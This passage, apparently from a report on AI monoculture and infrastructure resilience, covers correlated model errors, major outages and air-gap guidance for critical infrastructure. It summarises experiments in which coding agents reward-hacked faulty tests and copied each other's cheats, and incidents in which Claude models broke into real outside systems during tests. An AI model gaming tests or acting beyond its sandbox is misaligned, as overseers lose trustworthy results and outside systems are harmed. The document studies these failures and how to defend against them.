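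Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on what the researcher expects independent models to do. Their paper reanalyses data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-wrote.

Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Two models answer every easy question correctly, and each gets half of the hard ones wrong, independently of the other. Both are 90% accurate, so a baseline calculated from accuracy alone predicts that they will both be wrong on 1% of questions. They will both be wrong on about 5%, because all their errors fall among the hard questions. A researcher using this baseline would conclude that the models were unusually alike.

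When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had checked for difficulty in a different way and found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

Jo and colleagues show that the new baseline has its own weakness. They estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the analysis treats the affected questions as hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the excess agreement vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the data cannot show whether the models are alike or the questions are hard.

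The objection matters less to someone buying a backup than to someone studying monoculture. In the example, both models fail on 5% of questions whatever the reason, so a utility that planned for 1% would be unprepared. But the cause matters when the utility decides how to respond. If the models fail because they learned from similar data, a model trained on different data could help. If cold evenings are hard to forecast by any method, keeping spare generators ready may help more.

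Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how a gap in shared data can make different models fail on the same cases. If a rare kind of case makes up a share p of all cases, a random sample of n cases contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if one evening in a thousand is extremely cold, a random sample of 1,000 evenings has a 37% chance of including none. Every model trained on that sample could then fail on such evenings, and training more models on it would not reliably help. Increasing the sample to about 4,600 evenings would reduce the chance of missing them to 1%.

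### Faults that spread between connected agents

The experiments so far tested models that worked separately. When AI agents can see each other's work, a fault can also spread from one to another. Disconnecting them may then help, even if they all run on the same model.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions were to report such faults and not to cheat, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat had passed went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

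Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of that gap could arise because certain problems tempted agents throughout a network to cheat. But in a separate experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, adding one raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

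Rejecting cheats did not stop the cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Cutting the connection before agents see a cheat should therefore work better than marking it as wrong afterwards. Agents that have already seen one may need a restart. When the same agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

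Disconnection has limits here as well. In one experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, largely because they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Isolated agents with the same instructions could all start cheating on their own. Disconnection also blocks useful messages. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%, instead of 30%.

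The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this resistance may depend on the setting. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them involved programming, so the rates may be very different for agents that run a power grid or process payments.

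### From quiz errors to catastrophic failures

Shared errors on quizzes are weak evidence that models would fail catastrophically together. The models in these experiments often got 10% to 50% of the questions wrong, whereas a failure that shuts down a power system should be very rare. Two models could make similar mistakes on ordinary questions but respond differently to an extreme event, or make different mistakes on the questions but fail together in the event.

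Wrong quiz answers may also have different causes from failures in real use. Quizzes don't test what happens after a faulty software update, a hidden backdoor or the loss of a cloud provider. Two models that make very similar quiz errors might not both fail because of a bad update, since their developers release updates separately.

Knight and Leveson's experiment came closer to measuring rare failures because it ran a million tests on programs that almost never failed. A utility could do something similar by running several companies' models on decades of weather and demand records and counting how often they all miss a dangerous shortage. But to show with 95% confidence that two control rooms fail together less than once in 10,000 days, it would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a joint failure. Simulated days could supply the missing data, but only for dangers that the simulation's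 designers have thought of.

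## Outage records: which systems kept running

Large outages can reveal dangers that nobody thought to simulate. A single cause hits many systems at once, but some keep running. Those systems may have been far away, disconnected, built on different technology or lucky.

### Maersk and the server without power

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through the update servers of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, according to an account republished by the security company ISSP. It infected Maersk, the Danish company that handles about a fifth of the world's shipments, starting with a user in its Odessa office. Andrew Powell, who later became Maersk's security chief, says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that most of the damage happened within seven minutes. NotPetya destroyed 49,000 laptops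 and more than 1,000 applications.

The worst loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records who may log in and what they may use. Maersk kept it on about 150 servers that copied their data to one another, so any one could replace the others (Bekker, 2018). This protected Maersk against losing one server or even fifty, but not all of them at once. Maersk had 574 offices in 130 countries, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, but their distance from one another gave little protection because they shared a network.

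One copy survived, on a server in an African office. Bekker places the office in Ghana and Powell places it in Lagos, Nigeria, but both say a power cut saved the server. Neither account is certain. Powell joined Maersk a year after the attack, and BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* notes that the Ghana story comes from journalists rather than an official forensic report. Powell says Maersk flew the server to Copenhagen and used it to rebuild the network.

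The server survived because it was off. Having offices in many places helped only indirectly, by making it more likely that at least one would be without power at any given moment. Suppose each of 150 servers is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is offline at any given moment is 78%. If each is offline only 0.1% of the time, the chance falls to 14%. Deliberately keeping a copy offline removes this reliance on chance.

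The surviving copy met the fifth condition for a hedge because it helped the rest recover, but the recovery was slow. Restoring Active Directory took nine days. Powell thinks companies should aim for 24 hours because they can repair little else until it works. BTW Media reports that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days and put its losses at $250–300 million.

Maersk kept control of its ships in the meantime, and staff used manual workarounds for some of its other business. They also organised the recovery through WhatsApp groups on their personal phones, which did not depend on the company's network. But Maersk could not tell what was in its containers or where to deliver them, so the undamaged ships were of limited use.

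Of the outages described here, NotPetya most resembles an attack by a hostile AI, because its makers designed it to destroy online backups. But it was a fixed program that spread as fast as it could. An attacker able to wait might have struck again when the African office's power returned.

The case is also subject to survivorship bias. The server became famous because Maersk had lost every other copy and went looking for one. Companies that recovered quietly had little reason to publish their stories. Powell believes that NotPetya damaged about 600 companies, but estimating how much an offline copy helps would require knowing how many of them had one and how quickly each recovered.

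### CrowdStrike's update went everywhere

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). Customers ran the company's Falcon software to detect attacks, and CrowdStrike regularly sent it new patterns to look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature released in February 2024. The feature was meant to compare 21 pieces of information with each pattern, but the software supplied only 20. Early patterns accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. One of the July patterns required a specific value there, so the software tried to read past the end of its list and the computer crashed.

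CrowdStrike had a program that checked each update before release, but it was also built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 pieces of information, so it approved the faulty patterns. The utility's vendor had the same problem when its support assistant ran on the faulty forecasting model.

Geographic spread gave no protection because CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. A company with data centres on two continents could lose both if they ran Falcon on Windows. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. But a Linux backup would offer no special protection against a fault in a file that both systems used.

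About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. The company has since introduced staged releases, in which an update goes to a small group of computers first and to larger groups only if no problems appear. Customers can also choose where and when to install updates.

Staggering updates is an inexpensive way to separate systems in time. If the utility's second control room installed each update a week after the first, a crash like CrowdStrike's would disable only one room. But the second room would also get protection against new attacks a week late. The delay would not catch a defect that stayed hidden for longer than a week, as CrowdStrike's mismatch did for about five months before the July patterns exposed it.

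### A fault in one AWS region reached others

Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions, partly to keep a failure in one from affecting the others. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region lasted more than 15 hours and disrupted services such as Slack and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Computers find it through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program drew up lists of working addresses, and three copies of a second program, in separate groups of data centres, put the newest list into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region explains how two of the copies interfered with each other:

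1. One copy fell unusually far behind while installing an old list. It had checked that the list was current, but only at the start.
2. A second copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted the old list, leaving the database with no address.

AWS had designed the three copies to run "fully independently", but they all changed the same address entry. This redundancy was meant to protect the database if a copy failed, but it made this fault possible. None of the copies could repair the entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

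Customers who already had copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. Other services had hidden dependencies on Virginia, even when running in other regions. Redshift, a data analysis service, relied on Virginia to look up users with one common type of login, so those users could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half. Customers with logins stored locally were unaffected. Some people also could not sign in to the AWS control panel in other regions.

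Servers that were already running in Virginia stayed healthy throughout the outage, but customers could not reliably start new ones. A company with a spare server already running was therefore much better off than one that planned to start a spare when needed.

Engineers repaired the database's address within three hours, but the outage continued because the system that manages physical servers had to re-establish contact with a huge number of them. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and new attempts piled up behind them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but server launches did not return to normal until more than 11 hours after the database recovered. Isolated institutions could face a similar problem if they all reconnected at once.

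Automatic failover made the outage worse by removing working equipment from service after health checks wrongly marked it as faulty. Engineers restored capacity by turning automatic failover off. A utility that switches between control rooms automatically would need a way to override the switch as well as trigger it.

### Backups that spread the damage

*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) counts six large outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. In at least three of them, equipment or procedures meant to keep a service running helped cause or spread the failure.

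The Microsoft 365 outage began on 12 November and disrupted email for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries and was caused by a defect dating from July. Under heavy load, the defect froze the servers that connect users to their mailboxes, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). Three ordinary events created that load: maintenance reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service moved to the same servers, and North American demand reached its daily peak.

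As servers froze during Microsoft's email outage, the system automatically redistributed their traffic. More than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Overload spreads similarly in the sandpile model of Brummitt and colleagues. The defect that caused the outage was specific to how Microsoft had configured Windows for its own email service, so a company running its own mail on standard Windows would not have had it.

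On 13 November, an outage at the payroll and personnel software company Workday affected more than 10,000 companies. Kerravala attributes it to an unintended connection between Workday's disaster-recovery system and its main databases, so in this case the backup needed better isolation from the system it was meant to protect.

The same afternoon, communications and radar data became unstable at 17 of the 22 US centres that direct aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). It counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order as a precaution. Aviation can safely fall back on keeping aircraft on the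 ground, but hospitals and power grids have no equivalent.

The failure started while the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the main fibre-optic line there had a fault the technician did not know about. The technician "forced it through", and a flood of messages began on a backup copper line and spread across the network, according to the Associated Press article *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

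The parties still disagree about the underlying cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames L3Harris for misconfiguring the router. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the installed device, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). The Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026).

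If L3Harris is right, using different technologies contributed to the failure. Two types of router may be less likely to share a defect, but they have to work together, and engineers have to test every combination.

Disconnection eventually helped, as the network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Duffy complained that the company had taken too long to find and contain the problem. The ability to disconnect was therefore of little use until someone knew what to disconnect, and that knowledge is the fourth condition for a hedge.

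Owning the equipment did not guarantee protection either. On 16 November, a software bug in systems on JPMorgan Chase's own premises prevented many customers from logging in or moving money for much of the day. It also affected customers of other banks who were making payments to or from Chase accounts.

### Did AI cause the November outages?

Investigators and companies have not identified AI as a cause of any of the six outages. dpa-AFX's *Microsoft* (2026) reported on 13 November that Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor AI activity had caused its outage. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack, and the competing explanations for the ground stop involve a router, its configuration and a faulty line. Kerravala writes that none of the six was a cyberattack and that none appears related to another.

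AI could still have contributed less directly, for example by helping to write faulty code. Microsoft issued its denial three days before news outlets reported the July defect, so it does not settle whether an AI tool helped to write that code. Neely (2026), in *Outages are now a strategy problem*, reports that when Fox News asked the US Homeland Security Secretary about AI's role, the Secretary passed on a technology contact's view that existing programs were not designed to work as fast as AI. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and not about any particular outage.

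Neely also summarises a more developed argument by the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Marcus points to AI tools that produce vulnerable code quickly, AI agents with broad access to computer systems, and attackers who adopt AI faster than defenders. If all three grow together, failures could start to cluster even when their immediate causes differ.

The November cluster is consistent with this argument but could also be a coincidence. If outages of this size occur at random, at an average rate of two a week, the chance of six or more in a given six-day period is about 0.8%. A year contains about 60 such periods, so the chance that at least one has six or more is about 40%. At an average of one outage a week, that yearly chance is less than 2%. The cluster is therefore surprising only if such outages are normally rare, and how rare they are depends on which outages an analyst counts.

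### When an AI assistant went down

Microsoft's outage also took down Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into its office software. Outlook, Teams and the company's file-sharing services had problems at the same time. An employee trying to do Copilot's work by hand might have been unable to email a colleague or open the necessary file. Working without AI would then have required a telephone and documents stored elsewhere.

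Email users mostly had to wait. Office Watch told them that Microsoft had not lost their messages and advised them to check that important ones had arrived. To judge how well Copilot users coped, researchers would need to know which tasks the users postponed, which they did by hand and how many mistakes they made.

The Copilot outage was the loss of a shared service, so it provides little evidence of what would happen if several companies' AI models shared a defect. None of the outages described here came from such a defect. They were also fairly short, from under five hours for the ground stop to about ten days for Maersk's main rebuilding effort, so they do not show whether people could manage without a service for months.

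In most of these cases, people knew within minutes or hours that something had stopped working. A small part of the AWS failure in October 2025 was closer to a silent AI defect. The company's customer support site switched to another region as designed, but a system that supplied account information began returning invalid responses. AWS had built the site to bypass that system if requests to it failed. Because the system still responded, the site accepted the invalid responses and blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours.

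## Air-gapped infrastructure in practice

Maersk recovered because a power cut happened to disconnect one server. Several governments now ask the operators of water, power and transport systems to be able to disconnect on purpose and keep working. Most of these operators would stay connected in normal times and create an air gap only in an emergency. They can cut the connections fairly easily, but running for weeks without them is much harder.

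The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's intelligence and cyber security agency, set the most specific target in *CI Fortify*, published in October 2025. The agency asks operators to be able to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while delivering critical services. It also wants them to be able to rebuild those systems completely and quickly.

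The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its CI Fortify programme in May 2026, modelled on the Australian advice. CISA wants operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. It tells them to assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their control networks. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, says the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails. The programme is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *CISA's “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) that it will raise expectations in regulatory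 examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits.

On 28 July 2026, the two agencies, the FBI and other international partners published detailed instructions titled *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems* (CISA, 2026). According to the references in ISACA's *This Is Not a Drill*, CISA urged water utilities to protect their controllers on 30 July, and CNN reported a cyberattack on water systems in several US states on 31 July.

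### Six steps to a system that can disconnect

The agencies treat physical separation as a precondition for physical isolation. If a utility's control traffic runs through the same switches as its office email, the utility can't unplug one without disturbing the other. For the utility with the faulty forecasting model, the six steps in the joint guidance might look like this:

1. **Identify vital systems.** The utility lists the smallest set of equipment that can keep electricity flowing. Substation controllers would be on the list, but billing would not.
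2. **Identify critical customers.** It decides how many megawatts hospitals, water pumps and military bases need, which may be far less than normal supply. A water company has less choice, because its network isn't designed to favour one customer over another.
3. **Group equipment by importance and exposure.** Devices that matter equally and face similar threats go in the same part of the network.
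4. **Map every connection.** These include office systems, suppliers' remote access, cloud services, other utilities, and radio, mobile and satellite links. For each one, the utility records who owns it, what it carries and how long it can be down. If the forecasting model runs in the cloud, it appears here.
5. **Build separation and isolation points.** The control network gets its own switches, routers and computers. Nobody should be able to control its backup generators from the office network.
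6. **Write and test an isolation plan.** The utility disconnects all its vital systems in the same test, because testing them one at a time can miss dependencies. It also keeps a paper copy of the plan.

The fifth step is hardest for companies whose equipment is spread over a large area. A company with its own fibre-optic cables can reserve some fibres for control traffic. One that depends on a telecommunications carrier may have to settle for encryption, and the agencies advise it to treat the carrier's network as hostile. Encryption gives the company some protection against a spreading compromise, because an intruder on that network can't read or alter commands, but the company would still lose its link if the shared carrier failed.

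Another cheap option is to use software settings to divide shared equipment into several networks. The agencies call this "minimally effective" and accept it only as an interim measure, because an attacker who gains control of the equipment can change the settings.

### Disconnecting in five stages

Because disconnection disrupts ordinary business, the agencies recommend doing it gradually. Their example is a fictitious electricity transmission company, which takes these steps as the threat grows:

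1. It stops remote workers from reaching its control systems.
2. It stops staff on its own premises from reaching them remotely.
3. It cuts every connection between its control systems and its other systems.
4. It cuts the less important connections to other grid companies' control systems.
5. It isolates its control environment and vital systems completely.

The early stages are mostly an inconvenience, and they close a common route for attackers. Dragos, an industrial security company, reports in *Launched* (2026) that 73% of the incidents it has responded to involved compromised credentials for remote access. The last stage is far more disruptive. An isolated utility no longer exchanges data with its neighbours or the grid operator, so staff must do work that computers did automatically. The agencies advise utilities to plan for this with those partners.

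The company also has to define in advance what triggers each stage. In the example, the trigger is a worsening cyber threat. A warning from an intelligence agency would clearly qualify, but a run of low demand forecasts might not, because it wouldn't look like an attack. Dragos reports that 30% of its incident cases began with an operational problem the owner could not explain, and that 82% of organisations lacked clear criteria for when such a problem should lead to a cyber investigation.

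After disconnecting a control network, staff need to keep checking that nothing has reconnected it. The agencies recommend regularly trying to connect to the network from outside and to the outside from within it. If either attempt succeeds, the isolation has failed.

### Hidden dependencies

In 2021, attackers broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, which may have protected it but left parts of the East Coast short of fuel for a week. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the case to show how closely office and control systems can depend on each other.

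Many dependencies are services that engineers rarely think about. Control systems may rely on an office server to look up the addresses of other computers or to verify logins. Maersk lost its login service everywhere at once. A utility that disconnects from its office network could also lose this service, locking out its engineers when it needs them most.

Time signals are another example. Windows networks normally refuse a login if the two computers' clocks differ by more than five minutes. If two computers can no longer set their clocks over the internet and the clocks drift apart by four seconds a day, they reach that limit after 75 days. A utility trying to meet the three-month target would run into this problem, even if it had passed a weekend test.

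Shared storage and servers can also defeat isolation. Companies often run several programs on one physical machine, which may run both office and control software. Dragos describes ransomware attacks on such machines that left operators unable to see or control equipment that was still working.

Licences cause trouble mainly during repairs. A replacement computer may not run until it contacts its software maker's licensing server, which it cannot do in isolation. Crowell & Moring note that CISA wants operators to find such obstacles in their recovery plans beforehand. CISA also wants equipment makers to remove them.

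Suppliers can be the hardest dependency to replace. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 10% of respondents said they could operate indefinitely if their main automation supplier disappeared, and 58% said they would be down within a year. According to the joint guidance, operators in a crisis will also compete for the same suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. Relying on a supplier's engineer to arrive with spare parts might therefore be safe for one utility, but not if fifty isolate in the same week.

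Operators can remove only the dependencies they know about. In a survey covered by *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026), 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every device on their networks. The security company Claroty found game consoles, TV streaming sticks and Teslas on hospital and industrial networks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation*).

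### Why isolation needs offline copies

Disconnecting a network does not remove an attacker's software from it. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild, in case the malicious software arrived before the disconnection or activates afterwards, the isolation is incomplete, the operator isn't confident that the intruder is gone, or the normal backups are missing or untrustworthy.

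Intruders often wait before doing damage, so recent backups may already be compromised. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026) analyzed past incidents and found an average of 185 days between the first signs of an attacker and any effect on physical equipment. A utility that kept only its last 90 days of backups would have no copy from before an intrusion with that delay.

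The Australian advice is to keep tested copies of firmware, settings and procedures offline, with spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly. The SANS Institute finds that organisations often have backups they have never checked against the running system. Few rehearse a complete rebuild. Restoring tightly connected systems in the wrong order can prolong an outage or create unsafe conditions.

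Testing recovery plans appears to help. In the survey that Zorz describes, 46% of organisations that tested their plans every year and fully included control systems in them said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are based on the organisations' own estimates, and better-funded organisations may both test more and recover faster.

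### What isolation costs in security

The joint guidance lists three security problems that isolation creates. Isolated systems miss software updates, people outside the operator can see less of what is happening inside, and staff have to carry data in on removable media, which may be infected. Operators scan those media on a separate computer, which may also lack the updates needed to recognise new threats.

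Going without software updates looks more dangerous in 2026 than it did a year earlier. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. At that pace, they would record about 28,000 new flaws during three months of isolation. But attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, or about 400 of these, and a single utility uses only a small fraction of the affected software.

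Connected control systems miss many updates too. In TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report*, only 24% of surveyed organisations kept more than 90% of their equipment up to date. Dragos calculated that 3% of the industrial vulnerabilities it reviewed in 2025 needed immediate action, and that a quarter of security advisories offered neither an update nor another remedy. Three months without updates therefore adds less risk for a control system than for an office network. Isolation also removes most of the routes an attacker could use to reach and exploit a flaw.

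The rise in AI-assisted attacks strengthens the case for being able to disconnect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

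Attackers gain little from speed if they can't reach the network. Persistent attacks are a bigger problem, because a three-month target suits a temporary crisis. If heavy AI-assisted attacks become normal, operators won't be able to wait them out, and permanently disconnecting the most vital equipment will look more attractive.

Reconnection may be the riskiest moment. The utility's systems would be three months out of date, and attackers would have had that time to exploit newly published flaws. It would be safer to install checked updates first and then restore connections gradually, working backwards through the five stages.

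### Do air gaps hold?

The best-known air-gap failure involved Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems were not on the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate describes it as the first malware to target operational technology. The attack showed that a determined and well-resourced attacker can get past an air gap, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, who usually have easier targets.

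More often, the supposed gap does not exist. Palo Alto Networks and its research partners counted about 19.6 million industrial devices and services visible on the public internet in 2024, a rise of 332%. Many belonged to building-management systems, not power plants. Dragos found poor separation between office and control networks in 81% of its assessments. Both companies sell security products, and Dragos's clients may not be typical.

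AI developers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environments to the internet, so there was no air gap to breach. The models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. These cases give utilities a reason to test whether a network is really isolated before putting a capable AI system inside it.

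None of this shows how often air gaps fail, because the ones that hold attract no attention and an operator may never discover that one has failed.

### How many operators can isolate?

*Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) covers an analysis by the security company Forescout. The analysis examined 47,700 network segments at 209 organisations, according to *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク* (三村, 2026). Among segments with operational technology, 13% contained no other kind of device. This figure, widely reported in September 2026, measures whether segments mix device types, not whether they can run independently. A segment with only operational technology could still depend on an outside login server, and a mixed segment might run perfectly well alone.

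In the SANS survey, every security leader who answered said their plants would keep running if attackers fully compromised their office systems, according to Zorz. Of these leaders, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and the other 62% expected to get by temporarily on manual controls. The 696 practitioners were much less confident. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly capable of this, and 40% did not know.

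The 15% figure could understate the ability to isolate, since a disconnected plant can still use its own central controls. But 48 hours is only about a forty-fifth of Australia's three-month target. The leaders answered a more relevant question, but there were fewer of them, and only 14% reported routine technical testing. Neither result suggests that most operators could run in isolation for three months today. The Australian Signals Directorate expects some to struggle at first.

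One obstacle to isolation is that most operators cannot list the third parties they depend on, according to James Winebrenner, head of the network security company Elisity, in CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026). Another is the expense of keeping spare systems ready.

Outside inspections could replace some of these self-assessments with evidence. By May 2026, CISA had begun its first few assessments of operators' ability to run in isolation, but job cuts had hit the regional offices that support this work, and the agency was trying to fill 329 vacancies. In September it ended six free cybersecurity assessments for infrastructure operators because of workload concerns (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*).

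### Which AI failures would CI Fortify cover?

The agencies wrote their guidance to defend against state hackers preparing for conflict and criminals seeking money. CISA says the same planning helps with natural disasters, communications outages and equipment failures, according to The National CIO Review's *CISA Launches CI Fortify to Strengthen National Infrastructure Security*. Some AI failures would have similar effects.

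The guidance suits the loss of a shared AI service well, because operators who follow it already plan for losing their cloud providers and suppliers. The utility would still need another way to forecast demand, such as staff who can do it by hand. The guidance suits a spreading compromise even better, provided that the utility disconnects in time or has clean copies from before the intrusion.

Disconnecting a system does not remove a shared defect such as the forecasting error, and it blocks the update that would correct it. Offline copies might help in this case, because the model began to fail after an update and the utility could restore the earlier version, but they would not help with a defect that the model had from the start.

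A hostile AI resembles the patient intruder that CISA tells operators to expect, and it would have more trouble altering an offline copy than an online backup. But if the AI already runs inside the control network, isolation still leaves it with access to equipment it could damage. The utility would need to be able to switch off or remove that AI and keep the remaining equipment running without it.

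## Independent data centres that can run AI alone

A utility can switch off its AI only if people or conventional software can do the work instead. Otherwise, a utility that disconnects needs a compute island, where it can keep running a model. The island can replace a lost cloud service only for as long as its supplies last.

### How long a site could last

The American Security Project describes what AI data centres depend on, including electricity, cooling water, imported parts and trusted staff, but gives no figures for how long a site could run if deliveries stopped. Other evidence allows rough estimates, which depend heavily on the site's size.

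Power is likely to run out first. Batteries usually power a data centre for a few minutes until its diesel generators start, and the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. A diesel generator produces about four kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre. A small independent data centre drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about seven servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, would burn 600 litres a day. To meet Australia's three-month target, it would need 54,000 litres, or about two tanker loads. A 100-megawatt data centre would need 54 million litres, which it could hardly store, so it would need its own power plant and a secure source of fuel.

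Water is a similar problem for large sites. A medium-sized data centre uses about 110 million gallons a year for cooling, according to the American Security Project, so a three-month reserve would fill about 40 Olympic swimming pools. A small island can avoid this by cooling its servers with air or a closed loop of water. A large one may depend on a town water company with few computer staff. In November 2023, Iranian hackers forced the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to run equipment by hand. If a similar attack cut off a data centre's water, it could have to shut down even with full fuel tanks.

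Chips should last longer. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory interrupted its training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, an island with 56 chips would have about one such fault in three months and five in a year, so one spare server would probably be enough for a year. Other parts may be harder to replace. Power distribution units, cooling controllers and fire-suppression controls come from a few vendors, and American companies buy many circuit boards and optical components from China.

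Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave. They must live on site or be able to get there in a crisis. An isolated site also gives a few people extensive access, and American Security Project notes that no US federal rule requires background checks for people who can enter AI data centres.

The model is easy to store. A model with a trillion parameters, at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Staff can record a digital fingerprint of the file and check it later to make sure nobody has altered it, though a matching fingerprint doesn't mean the original was sound. Fresh data is harder to get. A demand model needs weather forecasts, and a forecast downloaded before the island disconnected would lose most of its value within about ten days. After that, the utility would have to rely on its own thermometers and meters.

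Like licences, the digital certificates that computers use to prove their identity to one another expire, and software can stop working when they do. Since March 2026, public certificate authorities have issued website certificates for at most 200 days. If an island relies on such certificates and they are of random ages when it disconnects, about 45% will expire within 90 days. The island can avoid this by issuing its own certificates.

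### AI that already runs disconnected

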